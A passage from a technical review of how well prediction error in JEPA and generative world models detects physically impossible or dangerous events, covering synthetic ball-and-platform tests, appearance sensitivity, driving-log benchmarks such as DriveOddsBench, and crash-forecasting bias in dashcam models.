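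$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.0078}{\sqrt{0.0157^2+0.012^2}}\right)\approx 65\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the 62% in the table. Comparing twins cancels the differences between scenes, so even a tiny effect stands out.

Using the highest error in a video instead of the average recovers much of the lost performance, because the average also reflects how hard the whole scene is to predict, which can hide a brief violation. With this change, V-JEPA did somewhat better than people. But when the violation happened behind a screen, its AUROC for objects that jump fell to 56%, and people did no better, at 53%.

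Ordinary events can also produce high errors. For example, an object entering the picture is hard to predict and causes a spike. Garrido and colleagues removed some of these spikes by predicting the same stretch of video from several context lengths and keeping the lowest error. This seems worth trying on a road camera, where new objects appear all the time. However, keeping the lowest error could hide a real anomaly that only some context lengths reveal.

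### Where in the picture the error arises

A correct answer can still come from the wrong part of the video. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and frames in which each violation becomes visible and measured the error there separately. Their main example is an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on recordings from cameras that infants and small children wore on their heads. On 150 pairs of videos, the two measurements gave the following results:

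| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct over the whole clip** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong over the whole clip** | 24 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of these, the impossible video had the higher total error only because of error elsewhere. However, this model got fewer than half of the pairs correct by either measure, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

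The same problem appeared in a model that had looked much better. When Xu and Cai averaged the error over everything the model predicted, a V-JEPA trained on another set of children's recordings was right about 80% of the time on whether objects move along continuous paths. When they used only the error at the violation, it was right 54% of the time. The same change raised the score of a larger model trained on internet video from about 68% to 73%. To check whether an alarm concerns the right object, an engineer should therefore look at a map of the error as well as its total.

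In one of Xu and Cai's IntPhys examples, three of the four models had a lower error at the moment of the violation in the impossible video than at the same moment in the possible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this is because the object was moving at that moment only in the possible video. Movement can be harder to predict than a lack of movement, even when the lack of movement is physically impossible.

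Camera movement makes matching videos even harder. IntPhys 2 has more complex scenes than IntPhys, with substantial camera and scene motion, and Xu and Cai note that V-JEPA models have done less well on it.

### A ball above a platform or a gap

In most violation-of-expectation tests, the impossible video also contains a particular movement, such as a ball hanging in the air. That movement may raise a model's prediction error whether or not it is possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated the effect of the movement from the effect of its impossibility by making the same movement possible in one setting and impossible in another.

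A ball falls towards either a solid platform or a platform with a gap in it. It then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Gap | impossible | possible |

Hristov and colleagues created 256 configurations that varied the ball's size, starting position and colour, as well as the camera position. They rendered all four cases of each configuration in three versions: the original colours, a hue shift throughout the clip, and the same shift starting after the first second. This gave 3,072 four-second clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first second and predicted the latent representation of the remaining three. Both outcomes in a given setting and colour version share the same first second, so the prediction is the same and any difference in error comes from what happens next.

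If prediction error measured physical impossibility, it would be higher for falling above the platform and for stopping above the gap. In fact, it was higher for stopping in both settings. With the original colours, the error of the impossible clip minus that of the possible clip averaged $-0.0067$ for the platform and $+0.0069$ for the gap. These two numbers allow a simple decomposition:

$$\text{effect of stopping}=\frac{0.0067+0.0069}{2}=0.0068,\qquad \text{effect of impossibility}=\frac{-0.0067+0.0069}{2}=0.0001 .$$

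Whether the ball stopped affected prediction error nearly 70 times as much as whether the event was possible. The result was similar for the lasting hue shift.

One possible explanation is that V-JEPA 2 predicts the ball will keep falling and makes little use of the platform, but the experiment does not establish this. A stopped ball and a fallen ball also end up in different parts of the picture, which could affect the error.

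The pattern fits the earlier results for support and solidity. A ball that stops in mid-air violates support, on which V-JEPA scored 98%, and a ball that falls through a platform violates solidity, for which Garrido and colleagues found no significant gain. Both results could occur if prediction error is simply higher when objects stop falling. This is only a conjecture because the models and scenes were different, but it makes a high score on support alone weak evidence that a model has learned about support.

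Hristov and colleagues also tested whether the error could work as an alarm. They chose the best single threshold on 24 separate configurations and applied it unchanged to the 256. These are the results with the original colours:

| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 8% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 88% |
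| Both | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 50% |

The detector raised an alarm every time a ball landed normally on a platform. Its AUROC on the gap was 88%, so someone who tested only that case might well have thought it worked. A different threshold would not help much, because on the platform normal events generally score higher than unexpected ones.

The test covers one family of synthetic scenes with few cameras, colours and kinds of lighting. Hristov and colleagues did not test real video or different materials, and they do not claim a general limit on anomaly detection. A model that fails this test could still detect a dropped cable, since that event may be unfamiliar in many ways. But the test shows that a higher prediction error in V-JEPA 2 does not generally indicate a physically impossible event.

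### Still frames and lasting colours

Two more experiments used Physion++, a set of videos in which objects collide, topple or get pushed by water, all in physically possible ways. Hristov and colleagues divided 192 videos into 16-frame windows and compared each with three frozen versions, which repeated its first, middle or last frame. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error on the frozen versions, even though a still scene should be easier to predict. In about 84% of windows, the original's error was no higher than the average for its frozen versions.

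A perfectly still clip may be unfamiliar to a model trained on natural videos, so the model's response to one could be a kind of novelty detection. The effect is still a problem for a camera at a quiet crossing, where very little moves for minutes at a time. It could in principle help detect the overturned lorry in the earlier example, but it would also flag every parked car.

When Hristov and colleagues shifted the hue or darkened the picture throughout a window, the average error unexpectedly fell. When they changed only the last four frames, which the model had to predict, the effect was too uncertain to tell whether the error rose or fell. So a change in appearance that lasts the whole window can make a scene score as more normal than the original, even if the training data contained few scenes like it.

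Both experiments used a smaller V-JEPA 2 than the ball test and computed the error differently. The encoder processed all 16 frames before the software hid the last four, so information from those four could leak into the model's prediction of them. A detector that receives only past frames might behave differently.

### Information the error does not use

The latent state may still contain physical information despite the failure in the ball test. Hristov and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, on latent representations of 228 IntPhys 2 videos, each in four versions with different colours or brightness. They tested the probes on scenes held out of training.

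| Representation | Possible or impossible (guessing: 50%) | Which of four appearances (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| VideoMAE2, which learned to fill in pixels | 49.2% | 95.3% |
| Simple colour and motion statistics | 50.0% | 79.1% |

A linear probe found only a little information in V-JEPA 2 about whether an event is possible. The probe's accuracy was 54.8% on the original versions alone. The two columns are not directly comparable, because recognizing a tint that covers the whole picture is much easier than noticing that an object has passed through a wall.

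In the last layer of V-JEPA 2, changing a video's hue moved its representation by about 8% of the typical distance between unrelated videos. The possible and impossible versions of the same video differed by only about 2% of that distance. A score based on distance in that space will therefore tend to respond more to a strong tint than to a violation of physics, unless the model predicts the tint correctly.

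World models that take actions as input gave a more encouraging result. Hristov and colleagues kept the observed outcome fixed and gave LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the related model JEPA-WM the opposite of the action that had produced it. The error rose in all three, so the models do use the action. But a change in hue that altered the picture by about the same amount raised the error more than a reversed action did. The increase from the hue change was about 16 times as large as the increase from the reversed action for DINO-WM, and about six times as large for JEPA-WM.

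This seems to contradict the finding of Maes and colleagues that colour changes had little effect on LeWorldModel, but they compared colour changes with teleporting objects, which is a far more drastic physical change than reversing an action. The choice of colour also matters. In the block-pushing task, the pusher is blue, and painting the block the same blue produced a higher error than painting it orange in 233 of 256 episodes, although both colours changed the picture by the same amount. A test with only one new colour can therefore understate or overstate how much a model responds to colour in general.

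### When a new colour is an anomaly

Researchers disagree on whether a detector should respond to colour. Ward and colleagues counted a recoloured block as an anomaly in their simulated robot task, so they treated a rise in the score as a success. Hristov and colleagues treat a response to a lasting colour change as a sign that the error depends on appearance rather than physics. If a detector raises an alarm in 80 of 100 runs with a recoloured block, it has a hit rate of 80% by the first definition and a false-alarm rate of 80% by the second.

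The disagreement becomes smaller once we separate objects that start with an unusual colour from objects that change colour during the video. An object that starts with an unusual colour breaks no physical law, and whether it should trigger an alarm depends on the task. A factory that makes only grey parts may want to know about an orange one, but a car should not brake for an orange van. Garrido and colleagues include constant colour among the physical properties they test, and Hristov and colleagues accept that an abrupt colour change may be a genuine violation.

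Even this distinction does not fully apply on the road. Traffic lights and brake lights change colour abruptly, and the brightness of the whole scene changes suddenly when a car leaves a tunnel. These changes are normal, but no general rule about objects predicts them, so a detector has to learn them from examples.

Before comparing hit rates, engineers have to write down which changes in appearance count as normal. It would also help to report results for appearance changes and physical changes separately, because an average over both could hide that a detector catches every new colour but misses every dropped object.

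Counting colour changes as unexpected events does not ensure that a detector's score will rise when they occur. Predicted uncertainty generally rose for Ward and colleagues' recoloured block, but V-JEPA 2's prediction error fell after a lasting colour change. A detector using prediction error could therefore miss such a change under either definition.

### A single frame has no speed

Several researchers have proposed changes to JEPA models that might make their errors more useful. One of them concerns velocity. A still picture of a car on a roundabout looks the same whether the car is parked or moving, provided there is no motion blur. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turn this into a short proof about world models such as LeWorldModel, which encode one frame at a time. If $q_t$ is the position of everything in the scene, the renderer produces the frame $o_t=g(q_t)$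 and the encoder produces

$$z_t=\mathrm{enc}(g(q_t)),$$

which depends on position alone. No encoder, however large, can recover a velocity that the positions do not determine. A predictor that receives only $z_t$ and the action can at best output the average next state over all velocities, so it makes the same forecast for the parked car as for the moving one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the published LeWorldModel networks on four tasks. Linear probes recovered positions almost perfectly but velocities no better than chance, even from three consecutive frames. Their proof does not explain the failure with three frames, since successive positions contain information about speed. The failure is consistent with Khan and Šiljak's result for DINO-WM, which also made little use of motion. The objects may also have moved too little between frames for a linear probe to detect the motion.

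Zhang and colleagues' proof does not cover V-JEPA, because V-JEPA encodes short clips and each of its tokens spans two frames. The blind spot therefore cannot explain why V-JEPA 2 failed the ball test. The proof also excludes Dreamer-type models, because they carry a memory from step to step.

TI-JEPA, the proposed remedy, splits the latent state into a pose code, computed from the current frame, and a motion code, computed from the differences between successive pose codes. The network that computes the motion code has no constant terms, so identical frames always give a motion code of exactly zero. The predictor has to forecast both codes. A separate motion code could be valuable for a detector because a sudden change in speed may barely affect position in the next frame. If a cyclist suddenly speeds up from 5 to 8 metres per second, then after one frame at 30 frames a second the bicycle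 is only 10 centimetres further along than it would have been, but its speed has risen by 60%.

Zhang and colleagues tested TI-JEPA on planning, not detection. The task was to bring an object to a goal and stop it there. Compared with a model that sees only one frame, TI-JEPA ended 55% closer to the goal with a simulated pendulum and 64% closer with a pole on a cart. Some of this gain comes from seeing earlier frames. In a test of whether forecasts differ for opposite velocities, an ordinary model with three frames did better than TI-JEPA for a freely moving ball and about equally well for the pendulum, but much worse for the cart. TI-JEPA did not improve planning in the block-pushing task. It corrects a real weakness of single-frame models, but these results don't show whether it would improve the detection of unexpected events.

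### Teaching the model about depth

Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, tried to make the latent state reflect the shape of a scene more than its appearance. Khan trained a version of LeWorldModel on about 31,000 frames from farm robots that the company Aigen operates. The robots' stereo cameras also provide depth maps, in which brightness stands for distance. During training, the same encoder processes the colour image and the depth map, and an extra term in the loss pulls the first result towards the second:

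$$\mathcal L_{\text{depth}}=1-\cos\big(\mathrm{enc}(x^{\text{colour}}),\,\mathrm{enc}(x^{\text{depth}})\big).$$

After training, the model needs only the colour image.

Khan then altered clips in four ways: the scene jumped to another place, time ran backwards, the brightness jumped, or colours were swapped. The average gap in prediction error between altered and normal clips grew from 0.067 to 0.120 on new recordings from the same robots. On TartanGround, a collection from a different, simulated setting, it grew from 0.035 to 0.099.

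The share of clips that the model classified correctly stayed at 78.7% on the farm recordings and rose only from 87.5% to 89.2% on TartanGround. A wider gap helps only if the scores of normal clips do not spread out by the same factor. If a change in training doubled every error, the gap would double, but the scores of the same clips would still overlap. The 78.7% accuracy is well below a ceiling, which weakens Khan's argument that the gap is more informative because accuracy can reach its ceiling on easy alterations.

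The gap for sudden jumps in brightness on the farm recordings more than doubled, from 0.114 to 0.247, although one might expect a model that has learned about depth to respond less to lighting. Khan counts this as an improvement because outdoor light should not change arbitrarily from one frame to the next. But a robot driving out of the shade of a tree might produce the same response, which would be a false alarm. Khan also gave the predictor extra capacity during training and did not test the two changes separately, so the depth maps may not account for the whole increase.

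### Checking the forecast before the frame arrives

Prediction error can be high because the event was odd or because the model made a bad forecast of an ordinary event. MEND, which Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, built for DINO-WM, looks for bad forecasts before the real frame arrives. It uses a second network, trained only on real transitions. For each transition, the training procedure adds noise of strength $\sigma$ to the true next state $z_{t+1}$, and the network $s_\theta$ learns to point back towards it:

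$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\;\sigma^2\,\Big\|\,s_\theta(z_{t+1}+\sigma\varepsilon\mid z_t,\sigma)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big\|^2,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

When DINO-WM forecasts $\hat z_{t+1}$, the length of the vector $s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1}\mid z_t,\sigma)$ indicates how far the forecast is from any plausible next state. The part of the vector for each image patch indicates where the forecast is wrong.

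Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simulated navigation tasks, labelling the half of the forecasts with the larger errors "wrong" and the rest "correct". MEND separated the two groups with an AUROC of 80% in one task and 69% in the other, compared with 65% and 63% for a simple Gaussian density. It can also move a forecast towards a more plausible state, which reduced the error by 6.4% and 3.0%. Reductions this small will rarely change whether a detector raises an alarm.

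MEND cannot detect a forecast that is plausible but wrong. If a van may turn left or right and the model predicts left, the forecast looks plausible even when the van turns right. In both test tasks, each action had only one correct next state, so the tests did not cover this situation, which is the most common one in traffic.

A monitor could use MEND to ignore prediction errors that follow a suspicious forecast. This might reduce false alarms, but it could also suppress alarms in unfamiliar scenes, where DINO-WM is likely to forecast badly and an alarm would be most useful. It may be better to apply the second network to the real next frame as well, to check whether that frame could plausibly follow the last one. Alrasheed and colleagues did not try this. The ball above the platform would be a good first test, because the network would have to score the ball that falls through worse than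 the one that lands.

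## Studies of recorded driving

Unlike simulated scenes, driving logs usually come without a record of what is normal in them. They contain a lot of traffic but few labels and hardly any crashes.

### Ranking scenes by prediction error

A test fleet records far more driving than engineers can watch, and most of it is uneventful. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Jaiswal, 2026) used latent prediction error to pick out the demanding scenes from 1,322 five-second scenes in nuPlan, a collection of real city driving. A small JEPA received the position, velocity, heading and type of the recording car and up to 20 other road users, but no images. It encoded the first 2.5 seconds of each scene and predicted the latent vector of the remaining 2.5 seconds, and the prediction error was the scene's score.

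Jaiswal trained the model without labels and checked the ranking by averaging the scores for each of nuPlan's scene tags. Stopping at a traffic light with no car in front had the highest average, 2.01, followed by turns across oncoming traffic and left turns. Following another car in the same lane had the lowest, 1.41. Scenes near several pedestrians also had one of the lowest averages, 1.52.

The scenes at the top of this list may score so high because the model's input contains no traffic lights, map or planned route, so nothing in it indicates that the light is red or that the car is about to turn left. The braking of a car in front gives a clue, which would explain why stops without one score highest. A monitor inside a car could use the planned route and the camera's view of the light, which might make these scenes score much lower.

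Jaiswal also called a scene complex if it had at least one of 18 tags for unprotected turns, crosswalks, nearby pedestrians or strong sideways acceleration. This definition covers 577 scenes (43.6%). The table compares the trained model with several alternatives. The constant-velocity baseline predicts that every road user will keep its current velocity for 2.5 seconds, and its score is the error in position. All figures in the table are percentages.

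| Score | Complex scenes in the top 5% | Complex scenes in the top 20% | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained JEPA | 56.1 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| Untrained network | 65.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 |
| JEPA that collapsed in training | 47.0 | 49.6 | 47.5 |
| Constant velocity | 50.0 | 39.8 | 43.8 |
| Random order | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The trained model gained 7.6 points of AP over a random order, but a network with random weights gained 5.3, so about 70% of the improvement needed no training. An untrained network's output still depends on how many road users there are and how they move, which may be enough to pick out busy scenes. In the top 5% of the ranking, the untrained network did better than the trained one, but that is only 66 scenes, so the difference could be chance. The trained model had also been trained on four fifths of the 1,322 scenes it ranked.

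The constant-velocity baseline was no better than chance overall. Jaiswal attributes this to the many complex scenes that begin with a slow, controlled approach, during which extrapolation works well.

So the model found busy junctions rather than rare events. Something that happens in 44% of scenes is ordinary traffic, and none of the tags in the group marks a crash, a strange object or a car on the wrong side of the road. The ranking could help an engineer a little in testing a planner at junctions, but it is not evidence that the score would detect an anomaly.

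### Motorway and fleet recordings

Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, compared prediction errors with physical measures of danger instead of with tags. They used 28,982 five-second scenes from a 640-metre stretch of a Californian freeway, each with one car and up to six neighbours. A transformer predicted how all of them would move over 2.5 seconds, and they scored each scene by its largest prediction error.

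Higher scores were weakly correlated with higher closing speeds (rank correlation 0.31) and with shorter times to collision (−0.24). The time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. A rank correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ranks.

Lyu and colleagues then flagged 2,832 scenes. Two simple methods, a rule for times to collision under 1.5 seconds and an outlier detector using four physical quantities, together flagged 86% of these scenes and missed the other 388. In one of those 388, a car drifts sideways and the car behind brakes abruptly, although the time to collision never falls below 1.5 seconds. Nobody labelled the 388 scenes, so it's unclear how many were dangerous. Some may be tracking errors. Lyu and colleagues removed scenes in which a vehicle jumped more than 10 metres between frames a tenth of a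 second apart, but a jump of 8 metres, equivalent to 288 km/h, would stay in the data and produce a very large error.

In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Waymo researchers Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) measured surprise using a model that predicts a distribution over a road user's future positions. They compared the model's prediction from one or two seconds earlier with either what happened or its updated prediction. One of their new measures, Antithesis, rises only when a previously unlikely outcome becomes more likely, so it stays at zero if the model merely becomes more certain of what it already predicted. They demonstrated the measures on two recorded events, a car cutting in and a car stopping abruptly during a right turn. They chose both events for being surprising, so the demonstration gives no false-alarm rate.

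Such events are rare in logs. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) therefore changes a recorded scene, for example by making one vehicle brake suddenly, and measures how much the predicted paths of other road users change. This finds scenes in which road users depend closely on one another. These scenes are probably more often busy than abnormal.

### One real future and sixteen generated ones

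A prediction error of 5 metres may be normal at a junction but alarming on an empty road. A world model that generates many possible futures could show how much error to expect in each situation, and a detector could then raise an alarm whenever the actual outcome falls outside the range of those futures. This works only if ordinary traffic mostly stays within that range. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often it does.

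The obvious difficulty is that each recorded moment has only one real future, so nobody knows the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues avoid it with an argument about ranks:

1. For one moment, let $Y$ be a quantity measured in the real future, such as the gap to the car ahead after four seconds. Let $X_1,\dots,X_K$ be the same quantity in $K$ generated futures.
2. If the model is correct for this moment, all $K+1$ numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, so every order is equally likely.
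3. $Y$ is therefore the smallest with probability $1/(K+1)$ and the largest with the same probability. Random tie-breaking keeps this exact when two readings are equal.
4. The probability that reality lies outside all the generated futures is

$$\frac{2}{K+1}=\frac{2}{17}\approx 11.8\%\quad\text{for }K=16 .$$

The result does not depend on the distribution, so very different moments can be averaged together. Conformal thresholds rely on the same argument, but here it is used to test the model.

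The benchmark uses 200 moments from 200 drives in Argoverse 2, a collection of recordings from US cities. Seven driving models and four general video models each received up to two seconds of front-camera video and generated 16 six-second continuations of each moment, 35,200 in all. Software measured the same quantities in the real and generated videos: the gap to a moving, braking or stopped vehicle ahead, the sideways position of a car in the next lane, the position of an oncoming vehicle, and the distance the recording car had travelled. The software's gap measurements are typically off by 1.3 metres, but it processes real and generated video the same way. Liu and colleagues first passed the real video through each model's own encoder and decoder so that it would contain the same visual flaws. They chose the main analyses before measuring any test video.

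All eleven models failed the test. The table shows seven of them. The spread ratio is the average distance between two generated futures divided by the average distance from a generated future to the real one,

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb E|X-X'|}{\mathbb E|X-Y|},$$

and equals 1 for a correct model, however many futures it generates.

| Model | Reality outside all 16 futures | Spread ratio | Main errors |
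|---|---|---|---|
| Orbis 2 | 28.0% | 0.76 | Futures too similar |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.5% | 0.70 | Futures too similar |
| ReWorld-Video | 30.2% | 0.79 | Futures too similar |
| Wan2.1-VACE | 40.6% | 0.66 | Futures too similar; vehicle ahead too close |
| Epona | 49.5% | 0.57 | Own car moves too far; vehicle ahead too distant |
| Vista | 51.2% | 0.49 | Own car moves too little; vehicle ahead too close |
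| DriveLaW-Video | 61.2% | 0.42 | Own car moves too little |
| A correct model | 11.8% | 1 | – |

The measuring software does not seem to be the cause, because the ranks nearly matched the theory's prediction when Liu and colleagues treated one generated future as the real one. Model size did not help much, since Orbis 2, with 1 billion parameters, came far closer to the prediction than LTX-2.5, with 22 billion. Vista plausibly erred because it received only the last frame and so had no information about speed.

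A forecast can pass this test without being informative. If it ignored the scene and drew its gaps at random from all comparable recordings, the real gap would also fall outside the forecast range in 11.8% of cases. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each model's accuracy with that of such random draws. Nine models were more accurate, led by Orbis 2, which had 56% less error. Vista and VaViM were less accurate.

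### An alarm for leaving the range

Almost everything in Liu and colleagues' recordings is ordinary traffic, so the measured rates are roughly the false-alarm rates of a detector that raises an alarm whenever the real outcome falls outside the generated range. Liu and colleagues did not test anomaly detection itself. Their recordings have no labelled anomalies, and they report no hit rates.

If such a detector checked one quantity every four seconds, or 900 times an hour, it would give about 106 false alarms an hour with a correct model, 252 with Orbis 2, and 551 with DriveLaW-Video. Checking more quantities would make false alarms more frequent. With five independent quantities, the probability that at least one leaves its range at each check is $1-(15/17)^5\approx 47\%$, even when the model is correct.

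Generating more futures widens the range, but a correct model would need 199 of them for reality to fall outside it only 1% of the time. The tested models benefited less from extra futures than a correct model would. With two futures, reality fell outside the range 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as it would with a correct model, and with 16 futures, 2.4 to 5.2 times as often. Most of the models also did poorly on shorter forecasts. In ten of the eleven, the gap ahead and the car's own progress had left the range in 20% to 83% of cases within 0.4 seconds. The exception was Cosmos3-Nano, whose rate for the gap was 8% at 0.4 seconds and 30% after four seconds.

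A monitor in a car might do better than these models did, because none of them received the car's future actions. Five predicted the car's own movement incorrectly in at least 70% of cases, and a monitor that receives the planned braking and steering could avoid much of that error. The sideways position of a car in the next lane should depend less on the recording car's speed, but it still left the range in 25% to 63% of cases.

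Recalibrating on normal data would fix the false-alarm rate. An engineer could measure the distance between what actually happened and the middle of the generated futures, divide it by the spread of those futures, and set a conformal threshold on the result. As long as conditions did not change, a 5% limit on false alarms would then hold even for a bad model.

The number of anomalies the recalibrated detector catches depends on why the actual outcomes fell outside the predicted range. If the predicted futures are correctly centred but always half as wide as they should be, doubling the threshold makes the detector as good as one with a correct model. If the predictions are always off by the same amount, subtracting that amount corrects them just as easily. But if the error varies from scene to scene, the threshold has to be loose enough to treat these errors as normal, so the detector can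 miss anomalies of similar size.

Suppose that in normal traffic, the errors in a good model's forecast of the gap have a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a poor model's 8 metres. Alarm thresholds of 5.9 metres for the good model and 15.7 metres for the poor one give each a 5% false-alarm rate. If the car ahead brakes for no visible reason and the gap ends up on average 10 metres shorter than predicted, the good model's detector catches this 91% of the time and the poor model's 24%. Forecast errors of this size do occur. In one case that Liu and colleagues picked out to show the failure, the car ahead slowed until the gap was 10 metres, while the gap was between 21 and 32 metres in all 16 of Epona's predicted futures.

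A single threshold can also hide large differences between situations. For Cosmos3-Edge, the actual outcome fell outside the predicted range in 15% of cases for oncoming vehicles and 77% for the car's own progress. Separate thresholds would even out these rates, but some scenes within each group would still be harder to predict and would produce more of the false alarms.

### Crashes missing from the recordings

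Liu and colleagues' paper opens with a case in which the car ahead braked, but none of the 16 futures from Orbis 2 showed it braking. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examines a more serious error of the same kind. Driving datasets contain almost no collisions, partly because the drivers who record them brake or swerve in time. Even dangerous moments in the data nearly always end safely, so a model trained on it learns to predict that they will.

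To measure this bias, the researchers took 100 dashcam videos in which the car carrying the camera crashes. They gave each model one image and the car's actual path, and had it generate video starting about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the collision. People who did not know which model had produced a video then judged whether it showed a collision. Vista and GEM, two driving models trained mostly on ordinary recordings, rarely generated a collision from any starting point, though they did so more often when the starting point was closer to the crash. The researchers' own model had also been trained on real crashes.

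| Model | Collision generated, 0.5 s before a real crash | Collision generated, safe dashcam clips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Corrected model | 86% | 8% |

On 100 clips from nuScenes, a standard collection of city driving, no model generated a false collision more than 1% of the time.

The outcome should be fairly clear half a second before impact, so a long forecast alone does not explain the low rates. In nearly two thirds of the scenes, Vista and GEM showed no crash because either the recording car left the path that the researchers had specified or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. In other scenes, the other vehicle swerved or faded out of the picture.

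The corrected model had an advantage because it had trained on other videos from the same accident collection, whose look may have been unfamiliar to Vista and GEM. It did not generate crashes for all such footage, since it did so for only 8% of the safe clips. But those clips end before the collision and often before any danger begins, so the test provides little evidence about near misses. Crashes also made up 41% of the corrected model's training samples, far more than on any road. The model can generate a collision when one is coming, but its training would not teach it how likely collisions are in real driving.

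The bias is harmful for planning. In six trials, the researchers had a pedestrian dummy cross in front of a research van and used each model's forecasts to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had entered the van's path, the corrected model's forecasts led to braking in every case, compared with 30% of cases for Vista. Before the crossing began, the corrected model's forecasts led to premature braking in 10% of decisions.

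*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) compares seven planners on a collection of unusual scenes such as road closures, accidents and bad weather. The Epona world model had the lowest average manoeuvre score, 2.74 against 5.06 for the best planner. These scores measure planning rather than detection, and a model that plans badly in rare scenes may still have a high prediction error there.

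### When ignorance of crashes could help

A bias toward predicting no collision harms a planner but could help a detector based on prediction error. Half a second before impact, Vista forecast no collision in 91 of the 100 scenes, so its forecast was about to prove wrong. The corrected model made this error in only 14. The same conflict arose with robot models that falsely predict a successful grasp, but on the road the mistake can kill someone before the alarm is of any use.

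Earlier work supports the idea that a model trained without crashes predicts them poorly. *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos* (2019) trains a network on normal dashcam video to predict where other road users will be in the next few frames. A collision changes their speed or position abruptly, so the predictions fail, and the method detected accidents better than the alternatives of the time. However, *A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection* (2023) points out that methods of this kind generally miss accidents in which the recording car loses control without hitting another road user. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) therefore combines three detectors trained without labels: one for the whole image, one for the relative motion of two road users, and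 one for individual paths.

Timing limits how useful such a signal is. While the real vehicles are still approaching each other, a forecast in which they are about to separate is only slightly wrong, and a monitor that predicts one frame ahead receives a new image before the error can grow. The error may become large only at the moment of contact, which is early enough to find the crash in a log but too late to prevent it. An alarm half a second earlier would help, because a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking hard, at 8 m/s², could slow to about 36 km/h before impact.

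As with the robot monitors, comparing reality with an older forecast should give a larger error but would also require a higher threshold. In the two events from Waymo's logs, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues found that Antithesis began to rise earlier and peaked higher when they used older predictions.

Training on crashes may weaken the signal. Under the earlier bound on contaminated training data, an event that makes up 41% of the samples is guaranteed only 0.9 nats of surprise from its rarity, compared with 9.2 nats for one that makes up 1 in 10,000. The signal could weaken less in practice, because flying debris and a shaking camera are hard to predict in detail even for a model that forecasts the collision, so the pixel error might stay high. The Wisconsin researchers did not measure prediction error, so the size of the effect is unknown.

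A car could plan with a model trained on crashes and use a second model, trained only on safe driving, as the normality model. A detector could then compare the two models' errors, as Ho and colleagues did for the gauge-reading robot, but nobody seems to have tried this on crash recordings. The models would also need to be much faster, because the corrected model took about 23 seconds to generate 25 frames.

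### Learning from labelled accidents

A system trained on labelled crashes can recognize danger in the forecast itself rather than relying on forecast errors. *FLaRA* (Caselli, Trinci and colleagues, 2026) used V-JEPA 2 to predict the latent vectors of the next two seconds of dashcam video from the preceding two seconds. A classifier then learned to recognize coming accidents from the predicted vectors. The training set contained 1,500 clips, half of them leading to a collision or near-collision.

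On 1,344 new clips from the same source, the system reached an AUROC of 87.3%. When Caselli and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2 and trained only the classifier, the system still reached 81.8%. Forecasts from a model that had not trained on these accidents therefore contain useful information about them, but extracting it required labels.

Forecasting may not have been necessary, since a classifier that used only the encoded video of the past two seconds also reached 87.3%. On DAD, a set of dashcam videos from a different source, forecasting raised AP from 35.8% to 67.3%, but that set has only 13 accidents among its 314 clips.

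*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes classifiers trained to predict when a lane-detection network would misplace lanes by more than half a metre. A classifier using features of the network's output did slightly better than one using its latent vectors, and combining the two improved some measures and worsened others. According to the paper, a network may also fail in states that were common in its training data, which a novelty score would not flag.

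Caselli and colleagues report an average warning time of 3.7 seconds, while human annotators could recognize the danger only 1.9 seconds before the event on average. They conclude that the system detects accidents well before a person could. But the 3.7-second average covers all alarm thresholds, including ones so low that almost any traffic sets off an alarm, and a warning time means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Two older methods in the same comparison had the longest warning times, at just over 10 seconds, even though their AUROCs of 41% and 46% were worse than guessing. The event comes about 11 seconds into the average video, so these methods were probably raising alarms almost from the first frame.

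## Reports from operating vehicles and the cost of false alarms

None of the tests so far took place in a commercial driverless service. The public learns about unexpected events in such services mainly from recall filings, news reports and operators' statements. This evidence is weak because the companies choose the wording, release no sensor data and seldom report how often their vehicles handled the same situation well. But it describes failures that happened on public roads.

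### Floods, ramps and traffic cones

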